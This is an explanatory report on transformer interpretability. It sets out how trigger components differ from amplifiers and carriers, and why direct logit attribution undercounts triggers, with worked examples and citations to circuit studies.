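# Triggers and amplifiers in neural networks: telling the component that starts a signal from those that strengthen it

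## How a transformer adds up its answer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace the computation through the network's internal parts to work out how it makes its predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as understanding the mechanisms well enough to predict what a network will do, or to meet another practical goal such as controlling it.

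Parts of a neural network can matter for a given behaviour in different ways. A trigger responds to something in the input and starts a signal. An amplifier sits further along and strengthens a signal that is already there. Common measures of importance can miss the triggers almost entirely. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the parts of the language model Qwen3-8B that lead it to refuse a request. The part that looked most like a trigger supplied less than 1% of the final push towards refusing. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, builds its answer mostly by addition, which helps explain how a trigger's share can be so small.

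### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (around 50,000 in some models). The network then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. An embedding has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains an attention block, made up of several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block, also known as an MLP.

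Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each one computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers around it. At the end of the last layer it equals

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum \text{(head outputs)} + \sum \text{(feed-forward outputs)}$$

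All the layers communicate through the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. It can carry many messages at once because different components can add vectors that point in different directions. Each vector stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. An early head can therefore add a vector that has no direct effect on the final answer but that a later component responds to.

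"Component" here means any part that an analyst treats as one unit: an attention head, a feed-forward block, a single neuron in such a block, or a learned feature. A learned feature is a direction in the network's activity that a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, has identified as representing one property. Analysts use features because the architecture's own parts are not always natural units. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. It is therefore safest to describe what a head does on a particular kind of prompt.

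Some new models replace the single running sum with hyper-connections, which carry several parallel streams and mix them between layers with learned weights. DeepSeek's V4 models use a constrained version (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and according to *GHC* (2026), several other recent models use a simpler variant that carries the streams forward unmixed. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not extend naturally to several, which prompted the experiments in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026). If the mixing weights are frozen, the final state of a model that mixes its streams is still a sum, but each term has passed through every later mixing step. Qwen3-8B has the ordinary single stream.

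### What heads and feed-forward blocks add

An attention head moves information from one token position to another, in two stages.

In the first stage, the head computes how much weight to give each position. It multiplies the stream at the current position by one learned matrix to get a query, and the stream at every position so far by another to get keys. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

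The second stage settles what to copy. The head multiplies the stream at each position by a value matrix, averages the results using the weights from the first stage, multiplies by an output matrix and adds the outcome to the stream at the current position. For position $i$, with weights $a_{ij}$ on the earlier positions $j$, the head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

An attention head uses separate matrices to choose which word to look at and to determine what it copies from that word. Elhage and colleagues found a quirk in very small models that shows this separation. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". From either "in" or "at", it looks back to "keep" and copies information that raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head must therefore also favour "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the word it looks from affects where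 it looks but not what it copies from there.

A feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream at that position by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe each neuron as detecting a pattern in the stream and adding a vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires.

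Because of the non-linear step, a neuron can stay nearly inactive until two conditions are both met. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the invented example of a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The neuron would not fire without the head, but the head itself adds nothing to the score of "Prize".

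### From the last vector to a score

The network predicts the next token using only the stream at the last position. It first normalises this vector, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned factor. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, called the token's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

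Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term by the matrix and adding the products. The logit of any token is therefore a sum, with one term from the embedding, one from each head and one from each feed-forward block. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this additive structure critical because it lets an analyst break a prediction down into the contributions of single components. Direct logit attribution scores each component by its term in this sum.

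The normalisation complicates the addition slightly. Its divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one component rescales the terms of all the others. Researchers usually fix the divisor at its value from the original run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logits are then exactly linear in what the components add at the last position.

A single logit means little by itself, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore compare the logits of two answers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.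 Over 100,000 sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, a value at which the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words. The logit difference excludes those words, as well as the effect of any component that raises both names' logits equally, which makes it useful for studying how the network chooses between the two names.

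The logit difference also suits a running sum, because a component that adds 1 to it adds 1 whatever the other components have contributed. Probabilities do not add up this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the logit started. They also warn that the difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, so it helps to look at the two logits separately as well.

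### Direct and total effect

In a simple example, three components, A, B and C, write to the residual stream at the last position, in that order. Each contributes directly to the logit difference. B also responds to a vector that A adds to the stream. C's output doesn't depend on A or B.

Suppose A directly adds 0.2 to the logit difference. B adds 2.0 if A's vector is present and nothing otherwise. C adds 0.8 either way. The logit difference is then 3.0.

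Setting A's output to zero while holding B and C at their original outputs lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.8. This drop of 0.2 is A's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through later components. If B and C instead recompute their outputs from the altered stream, B has nothing to respond to, and the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 0.8. This drop of 2.2 is A's total effect. The difference of 2.0 between the total and direct effects is A's indirect effect, which comes from changing B's output.

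| Component | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The direct effects add up to 3.0, the whole logit difference. The total effects add up to 5.0 because they count B's contribution twice, once for B and once for A. Total effects therefore can't be read as each component's share of the answer.

McGrath and colleagues define the same quantities for real transformers. The total effect of changing one component is the change in the model's output after everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change in the model's output when all other components keep their original values. The size of each effect depends on what replaces the component's output, which might be zero, its average or its value on another prompt.

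A component acting at an earlier token has no direct effect on the next-token logits, because its output must pass through at least one later attention head to reach the last position. When McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on recalling facts, changes to the early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

When B is an attention head, the arrow from A to B can mean that A changes what B copies or that A changes where B attends. The best-known example of the second is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in models with only two layers. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head at the second "Harry" attends to "Potter" and raises its score. It can locate "Potter" only because a head in the previous layer has copied information about the preceding token to each position, so the stream at "Potter" also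 contains the information "Harry". Judging that earlier head by what it adds directly to the score of "Potter" would therefore misrepresent its role.

A circuit is a group of components, with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John sentences has 26 attention heads, and its main path has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this to turn the attention of later heads away from "John". The last group attends to "Mary" and copies the name into the stream at the final position. Only a few heads in the final layers have strong direct effects on the logit difference, and the rest of the circuit works through them. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour, but it is incomplete and failed the hardest of the tests that Wang and colleagues set for it.

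### Matched prompts

Much of a model's activity on any run is unrelated to the behaviour under study. To filter it out, researchers use matched prompts, which have the same form and differ only in the cue of interest. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are in English, concern a landmark's location and call for a place name. A component that responds only to these shared features behaves the same way on both prompts, so it drops out of the comparison. The remaining differences depend on which landmark is named, and the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" measures their effect on the output.

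The choice of prompt pair determines which components a comparison can find. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" identifies the components that select which fact about the building to retrieve. Frank similarly pairs politically sensitive prompts with harmless controls to isolate whatever responds to the sensitive content.

Given a pair, there are two ways to measure how much a component matters. Attribution divides the score from an unmodified run among the components. Intervention changes a component's activity and measures how the output responds. For example, activation interchange replaces a component's activity in the Colosseum run with its activity from the Louvre run.

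## What makes a component a trigger, an amplifier or a carrier

A component is a carrier based only on how much it adds, which an analyst can see from a single run of the model. Whether it is a trigger or an amplifier depends on what makes it respond. To find that out, the analyst also has to know what the component would have done without the cue, or without the signal.

### Definitions and an example circuit

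The definitions apply to a particular behaviour, cue and signal. In a study of refusals, the cue could be the harmful content that separates two matched prompts, and the signal could be a direction in the residual stream that pushes the model towards refusing. Let $c$ be 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Let $s$ be the amount of signal already in the stream when the component acts, and let $f(c, s)$ be the amount the component adds.

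A trigger starts the signal that later components depend on. It responds to the cue even when the stream contains no signal, so $f(1, 0) > 0$, and does nothing when both the cue and the signal are absent, so $f(0, 0) = 0$.

An amplifier has no effect without a signal, whether or not the cue is present, so $f(1, 0) = f(0, 0) = 0$. It strengthens a signal that is large enough for it to respond to.

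A carrier is a component whose own output makes up a large part of the final signal, whatever caused that output. It can also be a trigger or an amplifier, but it does not have to be. For example, a component that adds the same large amount on every prompt is a carrier, although it neither detects the cue nor strengthens anything.

Whether a component counts as a trigger depends on which signal the analyst names, because every component after the embedding reads a stream that earlier components have already changed. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the head that Frank identifies as starting the push towards refusal comes just after the layers where another signal forms that marks the content as politically sensitive. The head responds to that earlier signal, but it is still a candidate trigger for refusal.

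An example circuit has one trigger, T, and two amplifiers, A1 and A2. T adds 1 unit along the behaviour's direction when the cue is present and 0 otherwise. A1 adds 3 times the signal it reads, and A2 then adds 3 times the signal it reads. The behaviour occurs if the total is 10 or more.

| Component | Signal it reads | Signal it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
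| A2 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The two amplifiers each multiply the running total by 4, so if T adds an amount $t$, the final total is $16t$. With the cue, T adds 1, so the total is 16 and the behaviour occurs. Without it, T adds nothing, both amplifiers read zero, and the total is 0.

A2 supplies 12 of the 16 units, so it is the main carrier. With different numbers, T could be the main carrier as well as the trigger. For example, if T added 12 units and a single amplifier added a third of what it read, the total would still be 16, but most of it would come from T. In this simplified example, T writes along the same direction that decides the behaviour, but a real trigger can write along any direction that a later component reads.

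A component can look like both a trigger and a carrier. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines heads that help a model choose the right name by lowering the score of a repeated one, as in the Mary-and-John sentences. In a model with 160 million parameters, the most important of these heads gives 93% of its attention from the last position to the second occurrence of the repeated name. Its output strongly lowers that name's logit, with a direct projection of −6.22. This makes it a carrier, but it also looks like a trigger because it attends to the word that serves as the cue. However, its attention shows only which position it reads. The residual stream at that position may already contain a signal from earlier heads that marks the name as a repeat, as it does in GPT-2 small. If so, the head is responding to an existing signal, which only an intervention on the earlier heads could show.

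### Writing more of the signal

A1 and A2 strengthen the signal in the simplest way, by adding more of the same vector. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, give a mathematical model of an attention head that does this. The head attends according to how much of a concept's direction each token contains, and it writes back along that same direction. If $s_i$ is the amount at token $i$, the head changes it to

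$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\gamma\, s_i s_j)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the attention favours tokens that contain the concept and $\lambda$ sets how much the head writes. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the head multiplies the gap between any two tokens by $1 + \lambda\gamma\bar V$. The quantity $\bar V$ measures how much the amounts vary among the tokens that the head attends to. It is positive whenever the two tokens differ, so an existing gap always grows.

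Suppose a text has two tokens that contain 1 and 0 units, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. The first token gives itself a weight of 0.73 and gains 0.73 units. The second weights both tokens equally and gains 0.5. The amounts become 1.73 and 0.5, so the gap grows from 1 to 1.23. If both tokens had started at 0, every term in the sum would be 0 and the head would add nothing, as the definition of an amplifier requires.

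The second token started with none of the signal and gained half a unit. The head copied the signal from elsewhere in the text and strengthened it, but an analyst who looked only at the second token's position would conclude that the head started it. For an attention head, $s$ therefore has to cover every position the head can read.

The model describes an idealised head, while real heads also contain other structure. Even in the model, amplification doesn't continue indefinitely. If the same head acts many times in a row, its attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the strong ones fade. Still, Goldberg and colleagues found heads with the required alignment for every concept in every network they studied. Removing those heads narrowed the gap between the strongest tokens and the rest more than removing random heads did.

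Neurons can amplify too. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the directions that neurons read with the directions they write in 12 language models. These models have gated feed-forward blocks, in which each neuron takes two readings of the stream, $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$, and adds its output vector multiplied by

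$$\text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}$$

Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and approaches the input itself for large positive ones. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it writes roughly the same direction it reads. One such neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "review" when the stream already points towards "review".

Because of the multiplication, this kind of amplification strengthens strong signals more than weak ones. If both readings are 1, the neuron multiplies its output vector by 0.73, and if both are 4, by 15.7. A signal four times as strong produces about 21 times as much output, whereas A1 would produce four times as much.

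These categories come from the neurons' weights alone, and Gerstner and Schütze left ablation experiments for later work. They counted two directions as similar using a cosine threshold of 0.5, which is fairly permissive. A neuron's output almost never matches its input exactly. For example, a neuron may read "Ireland" and write "Dublin". This strengthens a general Irish theme but starts the more specific signal for "Dublin", so the neuron's role again depends on which signal the analyst is following.

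### Raising the gain on everything

A component can also strengthen a signal without adding to it, by reducing the divisor in the final normalisation. This enlarges every logit, including the ones that produce the behaviour.

Researchers noticed that some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 had unusually large output weights but little apparent effect on any particular token. They called these entropy neurons because the neurons seemed to control the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

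In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues split the matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each one affects the logits. The effect drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction, so even a long vector along the last dozen or so directions barely changes any logit directly. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. They make the stream vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink towards one another.

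Suppose the stream vector has length 100 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 75. The new length is $\sqrt{100^2 + 75^2} = 125$, so the normalisation scales every logit to $100/125 = 0.8$ of its previous value. A logit difference of 3.56 between "Mary" and "John" becomes 2.85. "Mary" was about 35 times as probable as "John" and is now about 17 times as probable, although the neuron's vector does not itself raise either name's logit relative to the other.

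To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activity to its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed over 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, sometimes nearly all. Direct logit attribution also holds the divisor fixed, so it misses most of these neurons' effect.

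Entropy neurons lower the gain when they are active, so they amplify a signal when their activity falls. Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the strongest, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, on passages of 100 tokens that appear twice in a row. The model predicts the second copy with high confidence because its induction heads find the matching text in the first. The neuron becomes more active during the second copy and moderates that confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues kept its activity from rising above its first-copy average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron responds to a signal from earlier components. When the researchers forced three induction heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activity fell nearly to its first-copy level.

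Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. Later work supports the mechanism but limits what it explains. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor. In the retrained GPT-2 Medium, setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their averages no longer affected the prediction error. The model had also become overconfident, and its average entropy had fallen from 2.86 to 2.53, but Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons accounts for only part of the change. Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after it, so these neurons can't explain why the two versions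 differ in confidence.

Entropy neurons may also do more than change the gain. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is highest, but Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that setting entropy neurons to their average values sometimes changed a model's answer. Their prompts stated a falsehood and then asked for the fact, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Among prompts on which the model Phi-1.5 had originally given neither the true answer nor the false one, the intervention switched it to the false answer on 2.5%, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Among prompts it had answered correctly, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The effect is small, but it must come from something besides uniform scaling, such as a remaining direct effect on the logits.

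A component can change a model's confidence without changing gain. Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which adjust each token's logit according to how common the token is. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced the effect to a single direction in the unembedding matrix, which they found in models from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters. A component that writes along this direction moves the prediction towards common tokens, and the model relies on it most when the context is uninformative. Such a component changes confidence by adding its own signal, so in this respect it works like A1 and A2 rather than an entropy neuron.

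### Removing an inhibition

Some components suppress a behaviour by default. A component that silences one of them strengthens the behaviour, even if its own output adds nothing in the behaviour's direction.

A component can amplify a signal without adding to it directly, by silencing an inhibitor. Suppose the example circuit also has an inhibitor, N, after A2, which subtracts 8 units on every prompt. With the cue present, the total falls from 16 to 8, which is too low for the behaviour to occur. If a component R between A2 and N silences N whenever R reads a strong signal, the total returns to 16 and the behaviour occurs. R counts as an amplifier because it raises the total by 8 units but does nothing unless T has already started the signal.

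Removing an inhibition can also start a behaviour. Suppose that T, A1 and A2 are absent and that other components add 12 units on every prompt, but N normally holds the total at 4. If R responds directly to the cue and silences N, the total rises to 12 and the behaviour occurs, so R is a trigger. An analyst who searched only for components that add to the behaviour would miss R and find the constant source of 12 units, which does not depend on the cue.

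Some neurons have weights suited to the inhibitor role. Gerstner and Schütze describe depletion neurons, which subtract the direction they read, and found them mostly in the last few layers. The head from *Copying Before Suppression* inhibits the repeated name, which increases the correct name's lead without raising the correct name's score.

### Cases that test the definitions

An amplifier may have a threshold. Suppose A1 adds 3 times what it reads, but only if it reads at least 0.5 units. When T adds 1 unit, the total is still 16. When T adds 0.4, A1 adds nothing, A2 adds 1.2 and the total is 1.6, instead of the 6.4 it would be without the threshold. A1 now affects whether the behaviour occurs, but it remains an amplifier because it still can't start a signal from nothing, with or without the cue. The threshold makes A1 easy to overlook, because a test with a weak signal would find no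 effect.

A component can also respond to both the signal and the cue. Suppose A2 adds 3 times the signal it reads, plus 2 units whenever the cue is present. The total becomes 1 + 3 + 14 = 18. If T output nothing, A2 would still add 2 units when the cue is present. A2 is therefore both an amplifier and a weak second trigger that can't reach the threshold of 10 alone. The definitions allow this because $f(1, 0)$ is 2 and $f$ also grows with $s$. Reporting both the multiplier of 3 and the 2 units from the cue is more informative than choosing one label.

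If A2 instead needs the cue and the signal together, it is an amplifier that the cue switches on. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron a conditional enrichment neuron if it strengthens one direction only when a second, unrelated direction is also present. In their example, a neuron strengthens "review" only if the stream also indicates that a verb should come next. The neuron multiplies its two readings, so it adds nothing if either is zero. It therefore can't start the signal, even if the second direction is the cue.

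Judging by their weights, such neurons are common. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they also read, either strengthening or weakening it, and more than 80% of that quarter are conditional enrichment neurons. In many cases, though, the two readings seem to check for the same thing in different ways, so the second reading is not necessarily a separate cue. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" after "Oh" when both of its readings indicate "well". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this double check makes detection more precise.

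A trigger may also consist of many parts. If we replace T with 1,000 features that each add 0.001 units when the cue is present, together they still add 1 unit and the total is still 16. Removing any one of them lowers the total by only 0.016, and none of them could produce the behaviour alone, so only the whole set meets the definition of a trigger. If A1 also has the threshold of 0.5 units, it keeps working until more than 500 of the features are gone, then stops adding to the signal, and the total collapses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which examines how a language model notices that researchers have inserted a concept into its residual stream, describes a set of this kind with hundreds of thousands of features.

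A component's role may change with the prompt. One neuron in OLMo-7B can act as an inhibitor, because its weights suit it to removing the word "again" from the model's prediction. After the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, it instead acts as an amplifier and makes "again" more likely. This happens because the neuron's activation function, Swish, gives a small negative number when its input is slightly negative, which flips the sign of the neuron's output.

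A head can also change what it reads while its effect on the output stays the same. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a two-head model trained on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task. With one sentence template, the second head attends to the name that appears once and to the second occurrence of the repeated name, while with the other it attends to both occurrences of the repeated name. With both templates, its output mainly separates the right name from the wrong one. A head may therefore perform the same role on two templates through different computations.

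### Why "gate" is not a definition

Many researchers use the word "gate" for a component that controls a behaviour, but they mean different and even opposite things by it. Frank uses it for an early component whose state influences whether a later cascade begins. When this gate responds to the cue, the push towards refusal starts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, gates are late features that promote the default answer "No" when someone asks the model whether it detects an inserted concept. These gates have to become less active before the model can report the concept.

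The word "gate" has another meaning in gated feed-forward blocks. Every neuron in such a block, whatever it contributes to a behaviour, has a gate weight vector, which is used to compute one of the neuron's two readings of its input.

| Source | What "gate" refers to | Effect when active | Role under the definitions above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | An attention head in an intermediate layer | Starts the push towards refusal | Trigger |
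| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Learned features in late layers | Promotes "No" and blocks the report | Inhibitor of the report, carrier of "No" |
| Gerstner and Schütze | A weight vector inside each neuron | Scales what the neuron adds | None, as it is only part of a component |

The difference affects which methods can find a gate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses direct logit attribution to select its gate features, choosing those that push the output most strongly towards "No", but the same kind of ranking misses Frank's gate.

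The word "carrier" causes a similar problem. Frank uses it, as this report does, for components that supply much of the final output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses "evidence carriers" for the hundreds of thousands of features that respond to the inserted concept and suppress the gates. Each contributes very little, so under the definitions above none of them is a carrier, and together they act as the trigger.

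## Why attribution to the output undercounts triggers

Direct logit attribution (DLA) accurately measures how much a component's own output pushes the model towards one answer over another. But a trigger works mostly through other components, so its direct effect can be tiny.

### The formula

For a component $c$ that adds the vector $o_c$ to the stream at the last position, the score is

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{\gamma \odot o_c}{\rho} \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

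Here $\rho$ is the divisor in the final normalisation, $\gamma$ holds the learned factors that rescale each entry, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The two vectors $u$ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the right and wrong answers. Because $\rho$ is fixed at its value from the original run, all the component scores and a term for the embedding add up to the logit difference.

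Suppose the stream has only two entries, $\rho$ is 2, both factors in $\gamma$ are 1, and $u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}$ is (2, −2). A component that adds (3, 1) scores 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. A component that adds (3, 3) scores 1.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 2 = 0. The second component's vector is longer, and a later component may depend on it, but it favours neither answer directly.

The DLA score equals the component's direct effect when the replacement value is zero and the divisor stays fixed, so it is a good way to find carriers.

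### Shares in the example circuit

In the example circuit, T adds 1 unit, A1 adds 3 and A2 adds 12, for a total of 16. The table compares each component's direct share of this total with how much of the total is lost when that component's output is set to zero and the later components recompute.

| Component | Direct contribution | Direct share | Total after removal | Loss from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
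| T | 1 | 6.25% | 0 | 100% |
| A1 | 3 | 18.75% | 4 | 75% |
| A2 | 12 | 75% | 4 | 75% |

DLA ranks the trigger T last, but removing T lowers the total the most. Both amplifiers then read zero and add nothing, so the total falls to 0. Without A1, A2 reads only T's 1 unit and adds 3, so the total is 4. Without A2, the total is also 4, all of it from T and A1.

The direct shares add up to 100%, but the losses add up to 250% because they are total effects, which can overlap. A2's 12 units, for example, count in full towards both the loss from removing T and the loss from removing A2.

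The more strongly a network amplifies a trigger's signal, the lower the trigger ranks in DLA. If the amplifiers together multiply the signal by $G$, the trigger supplies $1/G$ of the final total. In the example, $G$ is 16. With four amplifiers like A1 and A2 instead of two, $G$ would be 256 and T's share would be about 0.4%, although removing T would still eliminate the entire signal. If T wrote along a direction that the amplifiers read but the unembedding matrix does not, its share would be exactly zero.

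### From a small share to "unimportant"

An analyst who dismisses a component because of its low DLA score relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The direct contributions of all the components add up to the score.
2. This component's contribution is a small part of the score.
3. Removing the component would lower the score by the amount of its contribution.
4. A component matters only as far as removing it changes the score.

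The argument fails because it assumes that removing a component takes away only its direct contribution to the output. This is true only if nothing later responds to the component's output. For T, the assumption predicts a loss of 1 unit, but the actual loss is 16. The contributions do add up once the divisor is fixed, and the component's share is measured. Judging importance by removal is also reasonable, although it can miss components that have backups.

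Removing components can also lower the output by less than their direct contributions. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and removed the components with the largest direct contributions to its predictions. The logit of the predicted token fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of those contributions, because the remaining components changed what they computed and made up for the rest.

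The size of a component's share depends on what the analyst divides by, because many contributions cancel. Suppose that after A2, one more component adds 40 units and another subtracts 40. The total is still 16, and T still supplies 6.25% of it. But the absolute values of all the contributions now add up to 96, and T supplies only about 1% of that. The choice makes a large difference in real models. Oskin treated each neuron and each single channel of an attention head as a component, 46,080 in all. The median number of components needed to reach 90% of a prediction was 53 when measured against the net total, and 23,971 when measured against the sum of absolute values.

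A small share isn't evidence that a component is a trigger, either. If 53 components supply 90% of a typical prediction, almost all of the other 46,000 have small shares, and most of them can't be triggers for the behaviour under study. Amplifiers can also have small shares. The heads that Frank tested as amplifiers in Qwen3-8B each contributed less than 1% directly.

### Three sources of error

Analysts misread DLA when they treat a component's direct contribution as its whole effect. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) list three sources of this error in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They used a form of DLA to find heads that retrieve information from long texts, including heads that attend to one word and write another. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with the tower.

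The first source of undercounting is the final normalisation. Gema and colleagues leave it out of their score, reasoning that it rescales all the heads at a given step by about the same amount. If so, their ranking of heads within a step is unaffected, but the sizes of the scores can't be compared between steps. Fixing the normalisation's divisor at its original value solves that problem, except for components that act by changing the divisor, such as the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied.

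Normalisation also makes it harder to check direct logit attribution by removing components, because removing them changes the divisor. In GPT-2, Oskin found that the effect on the predicted token's logit and the effect on its lead over the strongest rival had opposite signs in up to 45% of cases. The lead is the better measure because it is a logit difference.

Later attention heads can also make an earlier head's direct score too small, too large or even wrong in sign, because they can strengthen or cancel what the earlier head wrote. Oskin cites work by Janiak and colleagues on a four-layer transformer in which later components removed about 90% of one head's output. Suppose a head adds 5 units and a later one removes 90% of whatever it reads there. DLA assigns 5 units to the first head and −4.5 to the second, but removing the first lowers the total by only 0.5.

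The feed-forward blocks are the remaining source of the undercount. A head may write something that favours the answer only after a later feed-forward block transforms it, as with the head that copies "Nobel" in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

A learned linear correction can fix some of these errors. Gema and colleagues tried the tuned lens, which fits a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output from the stream at that layer. In Gemma-3-27B, it revealed two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had ranked too low to notice. But a linear map can't capture the non-linear step in a feed-forward block. Gema and colleagues class the effects of later attention as linear and therefore correctable in principle, but this is true only while the later heads' attention weights stay the same, so a linear correction also can't account for a trigger that changes where a later head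 attends.

Causal patching avoids these limits because the model recomputes everything after the change. Gema and colleagues ran the model on a text without the relevant passage, gave one head at a time its activity from the intact text, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Only two of the ten heads with the largest effects were also in the top ten by direct score in Qwen3-8B, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. The two methods therefore can't replace each other for identifying which individual heads matter. This doesn't mean DLA was wrong about every head on which the lists differ, since patching one head at a time can also understate the role of a head that works in parallel with others.

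### Extra credit for late layers

These errors tend to favour late layers. A vector from the last layer goes straight to the unembedding matrix, whereas many later components can respond to a vector from an early layer. Oskin added vectors at different depths. One added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths.

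Oskin also compared direct credit with causal effect in the two halves of the 12-layer model. The later half received about twice as much direct credit but had almost the same causal effect. Removing its 16 highest-scoring components changed 32% of predictions, and removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29%. Models from other developers did not always show this pattern. The test also leaves out early components that act only through later ones, because they never score highly enough to be removed.

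A ranking that favours late heads isn't always an artefact. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the ten heads that Gema and colleagues identified by causal patching also came from layer 22 onwards, so late heads mattered by both measures, at least for that task.

### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared direct and total effects in a large model when most circuit studies still used small ones. It examined how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, for a total of 5,200 components, counting each feed-forward block as one.

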